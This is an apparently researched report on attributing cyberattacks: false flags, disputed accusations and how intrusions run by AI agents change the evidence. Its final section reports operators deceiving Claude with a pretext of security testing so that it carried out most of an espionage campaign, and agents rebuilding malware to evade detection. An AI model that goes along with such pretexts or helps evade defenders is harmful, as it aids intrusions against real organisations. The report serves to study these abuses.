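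This did not rule out two separate intrusions. The Social Media Monthly's *TV5 Monde, Russia and the CyberCaliphate* reports that the security company Trend Micro considered that possibility, as well as the possibility that APT28 had passed information to jihadists. Trend Micro thought the second unlikely because APT28 had spied on Islamic extremists. The website's hosting is evidence against both explanations, since it connects APT28 to the people who claimed the attack.

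Governments took much longer to confirm the link. In October 2018 the UK government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks* listed "CyberCaliphate" as a name associated with the GRU, but did not list TV5Monde among the GRU's attacks. In 2025, 3,674 days after the sabotage, France blamed the GRU for it in the Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service*. The false claim can explain only a small part of that delay, because French investigators had doubted it from early on. Nobody has established why the GRU chose this station, though the BBC reports that analysts in London thought the GRU was probably testing a weapon.

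Guccifer 2.0, the supposed Romanian who leaked Democratic Party documents in 2016, was a similar invention. More recent groups are harder to expose because they include real volunteers. The Cyber Army of Russia Reborn (CARR) and NoName057(16) both appeared around the time of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and presented themselves as independent patriots. By September 2022, Mandiant had moderate confidence that the people running CARR's Telegram channel were coordinating with GRU hackers. Part of its evidence was that stolen Ukrainian files appeared on such channels within a day of GRU hackers wiping the victims' machines.

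The United States and its partners did not officially make the connection until December 2025, about 45 months after CARR appeared. They tied CARR to Unit 74455, the GRU unit charged over Olympic Destroyer, and NoName057(16) to a centre that the Kremlin had set up to monitor young people online. Investigators could neither confirm nor refute these groups' story just by finding a member who was a genuine volunteer. They needed evidence of who founded, paid or directed the groups.

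### Other spies' servers

In November 2017 Britain's NCSC warned about Neuron and Nautilus, two tools that the Russian espionage group Turla was using alongside its own malware, Snake. Two years later, the NCSC's *Advisory* (2019) said both were "very likely Iranian in origin". Turla had taken them, almost certainly without the Iranians' knowledge.

Investigators worked this out by finding the tools on more victims, many of them in the Middle East and some with no trace of Snake. On some machines, someone using an internet address associated with Iranian hackers had installed the tool, and a Turla server had later connected to the same copy. Turla needed the Iranians' secret keys to do that, so the two groups might have been working together. But the investigators also recovered a log from another victim, which showed that Turla had scanned more than 3,500 addresses for an Iranian backdoor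 and marked the likely ones "MAY BE SHELL". If the groups had been partners, Turla could have asked the Iranians where the backdoors were instead of scanning for them.

Turla had broken into the Iranians' systems. It copied lists of their victims, passwords and records of what their operators typed, along with the code it needed to build its own versions of their tools. The Moscow Times' *Hacking the Hackers* (2019) quotes Paul Chichester of the NCSC as saying that Turla wanted to "masquerade as an adversary which victims would expect to target them". Turla used Iranian tools and servers to enter organisations in at least 20 countries over 18 months.

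British officials knew of no public incident that anyone had wrongly blamed on Iran as a result. A company that found only Neuron on its network in 2018 and looked it up in the British warning could also have made the opposite mistake, blaming Russia for an Iranian intrusion.

From late 2022 Turla did much the same to a Pakistani group that Microsoft calls Storm-0156, which overlaps with APT36. Lumen, the network operator that tracked QTFY, was watching the Pakistani group's command servers and noticed 11 of them communicating with three unfamiliar machines, rented from a hosting company the group had not used before. Microsoft recognised the machines as Turla's. Turla eventually got into 33 of the Pakistani command servers, and by the spring of 2023 it had apparently reached the operators' workstations. The two companies published their findings in December 2024, two years after Turla's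 first known access. Neither said when it had first realised what Turla was doing.

Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* (2024) reports that Turla used different methods in two countries. In Afghanistan, it used the Pakistani backdoors to install its own malware on government computers, where an investigator might find it. In India, it mostly took files from the servers where the Pakistani group stored what it had stolen from military and defence institutions. Investigators at one of those institutions would find Pakistani malware and correctly blame the Pakistani group, but they could not tell from their own network that Russia had the files too.

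Turla may care more about the access than the disguise. Microsoft counts at least six groups whose tools or servers Turla used in seven years, and judges that the purpose was always espionage. However, some of Turla's files had names similar to the Pakistani group's, which may have been an attempt to pass as that group. One disadvantage of the method is that the other group chooses the victims. Another is that investigators may find Turla too if that group carelessly sets off an alarm.

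### Foreign words and tools

A group can imitate another state's hackers with much less effort by leaving a few traces in their language. In August 2021 Mandiant described UNC215, a Chinese espionage group that had attacked Israeli government bodies, technology companies and telephone operators since January 2019. The group left text in Farsi and file paths containing the word "Iran". It also used a tool associated with Iranian hackers, although the tool's code had leaked online. Mandiant could compare the rest of the malware and the group's methods with its work in other countries.

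Iran was an obvious suspect for an attack on Israel, so the Iranian traces only had to match what an analyst already expected. Mandiant published its report about 31 months after the first of these intrusions. It had been responding to UNC215's intrusions since early 2019, so that gap doesn't show how long it was fooled, if it ever was. Mandiant said only that the traces "may" have been meant to mislead.

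Some groups plant false clues without framing anyone in particular. Davis and colleagues mention Cloud Atlas, a Russian-speaking group that used a document written on a Spanish speaker's computer and added Arabic text and Hindi characters. An analyst who sees all three can tell that someone is planting false clues, but can't tell from them who it is.

The attempt to frame Poles for an attack on Ukraine was clumsier. On the night of 13 January 2022, as Russian troops gathered at the border, hackers attacked about 70 Ukrainian websites, mostly government ones. About a dozen displayed a message in Ukrainian, Russian and Polish telling Ukrainians to "be afraid". It referred to Volyn and other places over which Poles and Ukrainians have historical grievances. The image file containing the message also carried coordinates in Warsaw. Cado Security's *Technical Indicators of Ukrainian Website Defacements*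 points out that the image was not a photograph, so the coordinates could not have come from a camera and somebody had to add them by hand.

The Polish was bad too. Zetter Zero Day's *What We Know and Don't Know about the Cyberattacks Against Ukraine* says Polish journalists quickly noticed that a non-native speaker had written it, probably with Google Translate. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian official sites under massive cyberattack with a Russian trace* (2022) compared machine translations on the day the message appeared and suspected Yandex, a Russian service. Both accounts make a Polish author unlikely, and their disagreement over the service matters little because anyone can use either one.

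Ruling out Poland did not identify the attacker. A senior Ukrainian security official suspected hackers linked to Belarusian intelligence, but two people close to the investigation told Zetter that they had no evidence for this. On 16 January Ukraine's digital ministry said all the evidence pointed to Russia, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine*. On 10 May, 117 days after the attack, the UK government's *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion* said Russian military intelligence was "almost certainly" involved. British officials said they took this long because they needed 95 to 100% confidence, according to ITPro's *Five Eyes and US governments finally confirm Russia was behind Ukrainian government attacks*.

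### Disguise as ordinary crime

The same operation was also disguised as ransomware. On 13 January, Microsoft found malware on Ukrainian systems that displayed a note demanding $10,000 in Bitcoin. Two days later, it published its analysis of the malware, which it named WhisperGate, and called the ransom note a ruse. The malware overwrote files and had no means of restoring them. Every victim saw the same note, with the same Bitcoin address and no customer number, so a real gang could not easily have matched a payment to a victim. The hackers also offered stolen Ukrainian data for sale on 13 January, according to the US Department of Justice's *Five Russian GRU Officers and One Civilian Charged*.

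It took much longer to identify the unit. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (Adamov and Carlsson, 2025) recounts how security companies came to agree that the GRU was responsible, but not which part of it. ESET attributed the attack to Sandworm, while Microsoft eventually treated the hackers as a separate GRU group. In September 2024, 966 days after the attack, US prosecutors charged five officers of Unit 29155, which is better known for assassinations and sabotage. When Adamov and Carlsson ran eight standard classifiers on the technical evidence, five still attributed the attack to Sandworm. There is no sign that the hackers had tried to imitate Sandworm, yet the resemblance between the two units caused more lasting confusion than either of the deliberate disguises.

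When a group really extorts money, it is harder to judge whether it also works for a state. Warlock is ransomware that appeared in mid-2025, and some analysts suspect that it gives cover to hackers working for the Chinese state. In July 2025, Microsoft had moderate confidence that a group installing it was based in China, but had found no link to other known Chinese groups and could not say what the hackers wanted. In September, Sophos said it lacked the evidence to confirm even that the group was Chinese. In October, Symantec connected the group to older Chinese espionage, partly through a stolen certificate used to make malware look legitimate.

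The case that Warlock is cover for a state operation is therefore weak. Shared tools could mean that spies are posing as criminals, that a contractor's employees are earning money on the side, or that spies and criminals bought from the same supplier. WhisperGate's ransom note was recognizably fake because nobody could have run an extortion business with it. Warlock's victims face actual extortion, so investigators would need evidence of state orders or payments to show that the extortion also disguises a state operation.

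### What the deceivers wanted

| Deception | Probable purpose | Time until public exposure |
|---|---|---|
| "Cyber Caliphate" at TV5Monde | To blame jihadists | 62 days |
| Turla's use of Iranian servers and tools | To gain access and hide behind Iran | At least 19 months |
| UNC215's Iranian traces | To frame Iran | About 31 months |
| Polish message on Ukrainian websites | To set Ukrainians against Poles | Less than a day |
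| WhisperGate's ransom note | To gain time and hide the motive | 2 days |
| CARR's claim to be independent | To allow denial | About 6 months |
| Turla's use of Pakistani servers | To gain access and hide behind Pakistan | About 2 years |

Each time runs from the start of the deception, or the earliest known use, to the first public report that questioned it. For Turla's Iranian campaign, it runs from the first British warning to a Symantec report in June 2019.

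A deception can serve its purpose even if it doesn't last. The ransom note would have been useful if it had persuaded administrators to wait a few hours for payment instructions instead of disconnecting their machines, though there is no evidence that it did. A state that frames Iran for spying on Israel needs the lie to last until Israel decides how to respond. A state that only wants to deny involvement can use a less convincing lie. Most security analysts may have connected CARR to the GRU long before 2025, but until Western governments said so officially, those governments were under less pressure to respond to its attacks as acts of the Russian state.

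### Do false flags usually fail?

When the NCSC exposed Turla's Iranian disguise, Chichester told hackers who hide their identity that "our capabilities will ultimately identify them". Every case in the table fits his claim because the table can include only deceptions that failed. Successful ones are still recorded as attacks by Iran, jihadists or a criminal gang, or as unsolved cases. If investigators have exposed ten false flags, for example, the failure rate could be 100%, or only one in six if another 50 remain undiscovered.

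Leaks can reveal some deceptions that investigators missed. The Moscow Times notes that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, showed the United States and its allies using other countries' hacking operations for their own spying. In 2025 the Russian investigative outlet The Insider obtained logs from an unprotected GRU server. According to Adamov and Carlsson, the logs showed that Unit 29155's hacking team dated from 2012 and had used false flags in disinformation campaigns. Many security companies began tracking the group only after WhisperGate, ten years later. Neither leak shows how many deceptions succeeded, but both suggest that outsiders had missed a good deal. Microsoft also concedes that a "collection gap" in what it could see may explain why Turla seemed to behave differently in India.

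The record better supports the narrower claim that a false trail rarely lasts when many investigators examine a famous attack. TV5Monde, WhisperGate and Olympic Destroyer were all highly visible, and researchers publicly challenged the false evidence within about two months. Espionage attracts less scrutiny, and the longest-lasting disguises in the table were all used for spying.

### Why a false trail is hard to maintain

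Suppose the officer who stole the turbine drawings wanted investigators to blame another country, B. He could copy B's malware and change the language settings in an afternoon. But throughout the operation he would also have to work B's hours, rent servers where B's hackers rent theirs, and pay for them in a way that led back to B. He could not use any of the same equipment in another spying operation. The GRU apparently did reuse equipment in this way for the Cyber Caliphate's website.

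His deception also has to fit evidence he can't see. A network operator may have recorded the traffic between his relay machines and his office. An investigator may have unpublished samples showing that B stopped using the malware a year ago, or always protected it with a longer password. A third country's spies may be inside B's network, as the Dutch reportedly were in Moscow, and know that B's hackers were working on something else that week.

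Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the officer has a 90% chance of getting each of eight kinds of evidence right, and that the chances are independent. He would get all eight right only 43% of the time, and his chance of making no mistakes across five intrusions would be about 1.5%. But an investigator who checks only two of the eight kinds would miss the deception in a single intrusion 81% of the time. The officer's chances therefore depend as much on how thoroughly others investigate as on his own skill.

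Turla avoided most of this work because much of its false trail was genuine. The tools were Iranian, and Pakistani operators ran the Pakistani servers. But Turla still had to connect those servers to its own machines to collect what it wanted, and it could not hide that traffic from Lumen.

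## Which public attributions were disputed, and how did the disputes end?

A state can dispute an accusation even if it has planted no false evidence. Egloff's *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia* describes who disputes attributions and why. The accused government denies involvement and demands proof, and its friends may support it. Security specialists who distrust officials object to claims that come without data. Companies can win publicity with a rival theory, and politicians may resist an accusation that embarrasses them. The less clearly the published evidence supports the conclusion, the more easily they can all raise doubts.

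A government's denial is very weak evidence of its innocence, because guilty governments deny accusations about as readily as innocent ones. China, for example, does not publicly admit to any foreign espionage, according to The Record. An objection is stronger evidence if it explains the technical and other findings at least as well as the accusation does.

### Sony Pictures

On 24 November 2014, hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace wiped computers across Sony Pictures. They then published its films, documents and executives' emails. Sony was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill Kim Jong-un. North Korea denied responsibility but praised the hackers. On 19 December, the FBI blamed North Korea, citing similarities to the malware, servers and tools of earlier North Korean attacks, but gave no specifics.

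The sceptics had some reasonable arguments. The hackers had first asked Sony for money, and they publicly demanded that it withdraw the film only on 8 December, after the press had suggested a connection. Their malware also contained the names of Sony's internal servers, which an employee would know, but this was weak evidence of an insider because intruders who had spent weeks in the network could have found them. The security company Norse blamed a group that included a former employee it called "Lena". Other specialists, including Dmitri Alperovitch of CrowdStrike, supported the FBI.

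On 7 January 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, added that the hackers had sometimes forgotten to hide their real internet addresses, and that only North Koreans used those addresses. Critics immediately replied that an address can be faked or hijacked. Egloff concludes that pointing to declassified evidence weakened the government's case, because it gave critics something to reinterpret. But Comey had described the evidence without releasing it, so nobody outside the government could look up the addresses to check whether the critics were right.

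Another company, Taia Global, then alleged that Russian hackers were still in Sony's network. Its source was a Russian hacker who said he had worked for the Russian state and who supplied documents he said came from Sony. Even if the documents were genuine, they would only have shown that Sony had a second intruder.

Better evidence came later. The *New York Times* reported in January 2015 that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks since 2010, which would explain why officials were so confident but reluctant to give their reasons. In 2016 a group of companies led by Novetta linked the Sony malware to a family of tools in use since at least 2009, which made it unlikely that a disgruntled employee had written it.

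In September 2018 US prosecutors unsealed a criminal complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. The FBI had used about 100 search warrants to examine roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts. It linked accounts used in the Sony attack to accounts Park had used under his own name while working for a North Korean front company in China. According to the complaint, the hackers had also sent malware to people associated with the film and to a cinema chain, so their interest in the film seems to have been real.

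North Korea still denies the attack, and Park has not stood trial. Seth Rogen, who co-directed the film, said in 2018 that he did not believe North Korea was responsible, but few specialists now agree with him. Rich argues in *The U.S. Leans on Private Firms to Expose Foreign Hackers* that the rival theories created weeks of uncertainty, which undermined efforts to hold North Korea accountable.

### The Democratic National Committee

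On 14 June 2016, CrowdStrike publicly blamed two Russian groups for the intrusions into the Democratic National Committee. The next day a blogger calling himself Guccifer 2.0 claimed that he had acted alone, and posted some of the stolen documents as proof. The documents showed that he had access to stolen files, but a Russian officer would also have had access to them.

Guccifer 2.0's story soon lost credibility. Someone had edited one of the first documents under a Russian user name, the first name and patronymic of the founder of the Soviet secret police. The name could have been a joke or a plant. It was harder to explain why Guccifer 2.0, who said he was Romanian, wrote such poor Romanian when a journalist questioned him. By late July, specialists and some journalists thought he was probably a front for Russian intelligence.

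The US government did not publicly attribute the campaign to Russia for months. Comey drafted an article in August that would have done so, but officials debated it and never published it. According to Egloff, much of the delay came from fear of appearing to interfere in the election. The Russian state broadcaster RT spread Guccifer's version, and Donald Trump suggested in a presidential debate that the hacker might be Russian, Chinese or someone weighing 400 pounds. In December, after he had won, Trump still said the intelligence agencies had "no idea" who it was.

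The first official technical report, published by the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security on 29 December, made the dispute worse. It listed Russian groups and pieces of malware together without explaining how they were related. Many of the internet addresses it listed belonged to Tor, an anonymity network that anyone can use. Ronald Deibert, the head of Citizen Lab, called the report "a predictable failure" in the title of his critique. The report did little to support its conclusion, though the conclusion could still be correct. In January 2017 the intelligence agencies expressed high confidence that the GRU had used Guccifer 2.0, but left the underlying evidence out of the public version of their assessment.

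That August, *The Nation* promoted a theory that nobody had hacked the committee. File timestamps suggested that someone had copied a set of its documents at about 23 megabytes per second. Some former intelligence officers thought this too fast for a transfer across the Atlantic and concluded that an insider must have used a USB drive. But timestamps may record only the most recent copying, so a hacker could have stolen the files slowly and later copied them quickly between his own disks.

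The indictment of 12 GRU officers in July 2018 was much more specific. Prosecutors allege that on the afternoon of 15 June 2016 somebody used a Moscow server run by Unit 74455 to search for several odd English phrases, including "worldwide known". The same phrases appeared that evening in Guccifer 2.0's first post. If the prosecutors' account of the searches is accurate, no rival theory explains the match. Outsiders can't inspect the logs, and none of the officers has stood trial.

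Later arguments have mostly concerned what Russia wanted and achieved. In July 2025 the CIA released a review that criticised the January 2017 assessment for judging with high confidence that Vladimir Putin wanted to help Trump win. The review did not clear the GRU of the hacking. In *The Unhidden Hand*, Curlee (2026) treats the Russian campaign as established but writes that nobody can know whether it decided the election.

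### Volt Typhoon

China has disputed the attribution of Volt Typhoon more systematically than any accused state had disputed an earlier one. CISA and its partners describe Volt Typhoon as a Chinese state-sponsored group that prepared to disrupt American infrastructure. In 2024 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC), together with the security company 360 and a state laboratory, argued in three reports that the group is an American invention.

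For the first report, CVERC's analysts searched a public malware database for samples that the Americans had listed and found only 13, according to the Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party. They examined five internet addresses linked to the samples and found that another company, ThreatMon, had mentioned the addresses in a 2023 report on a ransomware gang called Dark Power. They concluded that Volt Typhoon was more likely to be a criminal gang.

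This link is weak in the same way as the relay address shared by the invented turbine and shipyard intrusions. Trellix, whose research CVERC also cited, rejected the connection with Dark Power. The Record's *Beijing accused of misusing Western research* quotes Trellix's head of threat intelligence as saying that CVERC used the company's work "to support a false conclusion".

CVERC found that ThreatMon had changed its Dark Power report after publishing it. The Global Times' *US side stays silent after US company found to have revised evidence* presents the change as a sign of a cover-up. It was fair to ask ThreatMon for an explanation, but a few shared addresses would not have been strong evidence even with the original version of the report.

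CVERC also wrongly treated a Mandiant statement as contradicting CISA. CISA had warned that Volt Typhoon exploited one type of network device, and Mandiant had written that it had not directly seen the group break into such devices. Mandiant was describing only what it had seen itself, and CISA could have seen more.

In *Volt Typhoon III* (2024), CVERC infers from the existence of Marble, a leaked CIA toolkit, that Volt Typhoon is a false flag. Marble disguises code and can insert text in Chinese, Russian, Korean, Persian or Arabic, which is a good reason to distrust foreign words in malware. But CVERC does not show that anyone used Marble in these intrusions. Volt Typhoon mostly worked with its victims' own software, so there was little code in which to plant foreign words. CVERC also writes that more than 50 experts from various countries contacted it with doubts about the American evidence,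 but it names none of them.

Each side accuses the other of acting for political reasons. CVERC argues that American agencies invented the threat to keep their surveillance powers under a law called Section 702. SentinelOne's *China's Influence Ops* replies that China is trying to undermine American support for those powers. Even if both are right about the other's motives, that would not show who broke into the water companies.

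Chinese officials may have privately admitted that China was behind the Volt Typhoon intrusions. In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Wang Lei, a senior official in China's foreign ministry, had linked the intrusions to American military support for Taiwan at a meeting in Geneva the previous December, as relayed by Paganini (2025) in *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure*. Most of the American delegation took this as a tacit admission. But the newspaper's sources were anonymous, and the passage quoted in Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* describes the remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous". A diplomat might explain why such attacks happen without admitting to them.

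### China's accusations against the NSA

Chinese accusations deserve attention partly because Western companies rarely expose Western operations. Egloff explains that these companies' customers, politics and priorities lead them to study other countries' hackers, and that Chinese companies increasingly report on intrusions in China.

Pangu Lab made one of the best-supported Chinese accusations in 2022. *Details of an NSA Hacking Operation* (Schneier, 2022) summarises the company's claim that the Equation Group, a name for NSA hackers, had attacked 287 targets in 45 countries over more than ten years. Pangu had noticed the operation in 2013 and later matched it to Equation Group tools published by a group called the Shadow Brokers. The Shadow Brokers began leaking in 2016, so if Pangu's date is right, the operation it noticed could not have been the work of an impostor who learned to imitate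 the NSA from the leak.

China's accusation that the NSA broke into the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time, is harder to assess. The Ministry of State Security claimed to have evidence when it posted the accusation on 19 October 2025, but it gave none, Fortune (2025) reported. China's computer emergency response team, CNCERT, however, published a technical account the same day, which appears in Huanqiu's *铁证如山!美方网攻我国授时中心过程公布*.

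CNCERT says the intruders began in March 2022 by spying on the phones of more than ten employees. That September they took the login details for an office computer from a network administrator's phone. Between April and August 2023 they logged in to that computer more than 80 times through an anonymising network. They later installed spying tools and used them to reach other machines. CNCERT counted 42 tools, modules and malicious files.

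CNCERT's main reason for blaming the NSA is that one tool closely resembles DanderSpritz, an NSA hacking program, in structure and code. But the Shadow Brokers published DanderSpritz in April 2017, so other groups could have studied or adapted it. CNCERT dates the tool's modules to between 2016 and 2018. Modules built before the leak would point to the NSA, but build dates are easy to forge. CNCERT also notes that another tool starts itself from the same part of the Windows registry as Equation Group malware, but many unrelated groups use that method.

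CNCERT also attributes the phone attacks to Operation Triangulation, a campaign against iPhones that Kaspersky exposed in 2023. This link could be strong evidence, because Triangulation used unpublished flaws that few groups could have obtained. But it would identify the NSA only if the NSA ran Triangulation, which nobody has publicly proved. Kaspersky named no state, and Russia's FSB blamed the NSA without publishing its evidence.

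The NSA is a plausible suspect, since leaked documents show that it has spied on Chinese networks, but the published evidence does not rule out others. In August 2026 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, complained that Washington had never responded to the accusation (Feng, 2026, *China rejects US cyber smear*), but American silence is no better as evidence than a Chinese denial.

When asked about QTFY, which the United States had accused the day before, Lin said the American statement "lacks evidence". In the remarks Feng quotes, he did not address the email accounts or domain payments in the FBI's affidavit. The company 360 told the same newspaper that it had helped trace attacks on the 2025 Asian Winter Games to an NSA unit and specific people. Chinese authorities counted more than 270,000 attacks from abroad on the Games, but that total may include the automated probes that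 any public website receives.

The same tests expose weaknesses on both sides, though not equally serious ones.

| Test | China runs Volt Typhoon (US and allies) | Volt Typhoon is an American invention (CVERC) | The NSA hacked the time centre (CNCERT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published evidence | Detailed methods and some indicators | 13 samples, five addresses and a leaked toolkit | A timeline, descriptions of tools and some server addresses |
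| Could others have left the traces? | Yes, for many of the methods | Yes, because groups share addresses | Yes, because NSA tools leaked |
| Support from others | Several Western companies and allied governments | Trellix rejects the use of its research | Little outside China |
| Evidence of government orders | Mostly secret, apart from the reported remarks in Geneva | None | None published |

The American case is stronger mainly because several companies investigated Volt Typhoon in different victims' networks. But nearly all of those companies are Western, and the public still has to trust the agencies about who sponsors the group. If CNCERT gave its samples to investigators in several countries, they could at least check whether the samples resemble DanderSpritz.

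### Two suspicions that proved wrong

In February 1998, intruders broke into unclassified US military computers while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Some of the traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and senior officials suspected Iraq. Within weeks, investigators traced the intrusions, which they called Solar Sunrise, to two teenagers in California and Ehud Tenenbaum, an 18-year-old Israeli who had advised them. All three eventually pleaded guilty. Because the government had been cautious and had not formally accused Iraq, its wrong guess never became an official attribution.

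In November 2011 an Illinois state intelligence centre reported that someone using a Russian internet address had hacked a water company's control system and burned out a pump. The report leaked, and the press described the incident as possibly the first foreign cyberattack on an American utility. One of the company's contractors had logged in from that address five months earlier, when the company asked him for help during his family holiday in Russia. His user name was in the logs beside the address, but nobody had phoned him. Federal investigators found no evidence of an intrusion.

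In both cases, investigators inferred too much from the country a connection came from, and existing tensions made the inference seem reasonable. They could correct themselves quickly because they could reach the people involved. A GRU officer wrongly accused of another unit's work would be unlikely to come forward and explain.

### What ends a dispute

| Outcome by December 2026 | Cases | Main reason |
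|---|---|---|
| Settled by later evidence | Solar Sunrise, the Illinois pump | Investigators reached the people responsible |
| Settled for most experts, but denied by the accused | Sony, the Democratic National Committee | Records from the hackers' accounts and servers |
| Settled for most Western experts, but denied by the accused | Volt Typhoon | Several companies and governments agreed |
| Open | The time centre | Outsiders have not tested the main evidence |

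Technical detail helps when outsiders can check it and it answers the objection they raised. The IP addresses Comey mentioned did not persuade his critics, and the long list published after the Democratic hack gave them new arguments. The Sony complaint was more persuasive because it linked the attack to a named person through many accounts, and an innocent explanation would have to cover all of them.

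Legal process mattered in these cases mostly because it gave investigators access to private records, but it did not test their conclusions. Grindal, Kuerbis and colleagues point out in *Institutionalizing Transnational Cyber Attribution* that American grand juries meet in secret. People who already distrust the US government have little reason to trust it more after it files charges.

Agreement among governments can also look more independent than it is. Three months after the Five Eyes countries blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, Britain's attorney general argued that an assessment becomes more certain as more states join in the work. But Egloff notes that New Zealand had made no assessment of its own, and Canada blamed only "actors in Russia". A statement signed by five governments is therefore weaker confirmation than two governments reaching the same conclusion from different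 evidence.

Time helps settle a dispute only if new evidence appears, and it can also entrench the first story people hear. Egloff cites research by Marcus Schulzke suggesting that people dislike ambiguity about threatening events, so many choose a culprit before investigators have finished. A delay of several months gives the accused state time to blame someone else.

### An independent investigator

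Several researchers have proposed taking attribution away from governments. In a study that Microsoft paid for, Davis and colleagues propose an independent body of companies and researchers that would attribute attacks but leave punishment to others. Egloff proposes that universities in several regions examine disputed cases, so that researchers elsewhere could correct a team that favoured its own government. Both ideas would help countries without their own investigators, which otherwise have to take accusations on trust.

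Governments have tried something more modest, such as the American review board that included outside experts and tied the theft of officials' email to China in 2024. The US government dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Salt Typhoon. Even excellent work by a board that the accusing government can dissolve would be unlikely to persuade Beijing.

In the volume edited by Levite and colleagues, the US naval officer Scott Collard proposes handling some disputes in private. His model is a 1972 agreement under which American and Soviet officials discussed dangerous encounters between their ships through naval attachés and at annual meetings. Such talks could spare both sides the pressure to respond in public. But the comparison is limited, because a government accused of hacking can deny any involvement, whereas two navies usually know that their ships have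 met.

The main objection to an independent investigator is that it would have no secret intelligence and no power to search anyone's email, so it could not have obtained the search logs from the Moscow server or the accounts that linked Park to the Sony attack. Davis and colleagues reply that private investigators have reached high confidence in many cases without spies.

An independent body would probably be more useful for finding bad arguments than for proving who was responsible. Anyone with the right files could have shown that Olympic Destroyer's header was forged, that a few shared IP addresses did not prove Volt Typhoon was Dark Power, or that a Russian IP address did not prove a Russian attack on a pump. An independent body could make such checks quickly and publish the results without either government's control. Identifying the hackers' employer would often still require evidence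 that only a government could supply.

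## Do intrusions run by AI agents leave less to attribute?

Intrusions run by AI agents leave weaker clues about the people behind them, but they can also leave a new kind of record. An agent is a program in which an AI model carries out a task in many steps, running commands and using the results to choose the next step. It doesn't need sleep, so its hours of activity reveal less about the operator's time zone, and it rarely makes the grammar mistakes that would suggest a native language. The operator must still get servers and accounts and choose whom to attack. Someone may also hold a log of every instruction the operator gave the agent.

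### What an agent changes

Suppose the officer who stole the turbine drawings had given most of the work to an agent.

| Evidence | If the officer does the work | If an agent does it |
|---|---|---|
| Times of commands | Follow his working day | Mostly follow the agent's tasks |
| Language | May contain a foreigner's mistakes | Few mistakes, in whatever language he asks for |
| Malware | Often reuses his unit's older code | May be new for each victim |
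| Skill | May suggest a well-funded state | Tells investigators little |
| Servers and accounts | He has to rent, register or steal them | The same |
| Choice of victim | Reflects what his employer wants | The same |
| Written instructions | Rarely recorded | Logged by the AI company or on his own machine |

The operator's working hours become hard to infer because the operator does so little. In one example from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), an agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while its operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign. Six timestamps are too few to reveal a working day, and the victim can't distinguish them from the thousands the agent produced.

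Language mistakes will probably become rarer too. The clumsy Polish in a threat posted on Ukrainian websites in 2022 helped to rule out a Polish author, but a current model would write the same threat fluently.

Analysts have often taken skill as a sign that a state was involved. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that sophistication is no longer a reliable guide to who is behind an operation. One of its examples is a single French-speaking activist who used Claude to target 42 political parties, media outlets and other organisations, and broke into at least 14.

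### New code, old connections

AI makes it easier to write new malware for each intrusion, so investigators may find less code that matches earlier intrusions. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) predicts that grouping intrusions is "about to get a lot harder". Its example is SilkParasite, a group that spied on governments in Central Asia with seven remote-control programs in four programming languages. *SilkParasite* (Zugec, 2026) explains that two of the programs are so similar in design that somebody may have written one specification and had an AI model implement it twice. The security company Bitdefender, which discovered the group, has only medium confidence that AI helped to write the code.

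Bitdefender could still put all seven programs in one intrusion set, because the intruders had used one of them to install the other six. It also concluded with medium confidence that the group was linked to China, though it did not name an organisation. Another company had already connected one of the programs to a Chinese group, some of the internet addresses belonged to China Unicom's network, and the victims included officials who make economic decisions in a region where China is investing heavily. The researchers also inferred from the times of 37 commands that the operators were in a time zone eight hours ahead of Greenwich, which China, Singapore and several other countries use.

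SilkParasite suggests that investigators can attribute an intrusion to a country even when the code is unfamiliar. It is weaker evidence about intrusions in which an agent also issues the commands, because people still ran the SilkParasite intrusions and AI seems only to have helped write the tools.

### What an AI company can see

Many attackers use a hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers. The provider can log what the customer asks for and what the model does, and it usually knows the account's email address, payment details and the internet addresses it connects from. It may also see one customer attacking many organisations, which a victim can't see from its own network.

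Anthropic used its records this way in mid-September 2025, when it noticed suspicious activity and traced it to a campaign against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators had told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude then did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, mostly with tools that anyone can download. Anthropic spent ten days working out how far the campaign reached, banning accounts and alerting the authorities and victims.

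On 13 November, about two months after detecting the campaign, Anthropic publicly attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. In its shorter announcement, Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in this attribution. Its full report describes in detail how the group used Claude but does not explain how Anthropic linked the group to the Chinese state, and it lists no addresses or files that other investigators could check. The records are strong evidence that somebody used Claude to break into these organisations, but readers have to take Anthropic's word for who sponsored the campaign, much as they have to take governments' word in many official attributions.

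Anthropic's 2026 report explained more of its reasoning in a Russian case. Agents rebuilt one group's malware whenever a security product detected it, so defenders could no longer rely on recognising a file. But the group kept choosing targets that matter to Russia, including Ukrainian officials and makers of drone components. One operator spoke Russian and called himself "JackPoterz". Anthropic described its attribution as "consistent with" public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, another name for APT29. That phrase is weaker than "high confidence", because evidence can be consistent with several suspects.

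A provider may also identify the intruders but not their employer. Anthropic traced another operation to Chinese speakers who probably live in Changsha, and identified two of them as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a hacking job at another. The group targeted roughly 50 organisations, including several governments, and gathered public material on foreign armed forces. A foreign ministry that found these intruders might well suspect an intelligence service. Anthropic called the operation espionage but named no state sponsor.

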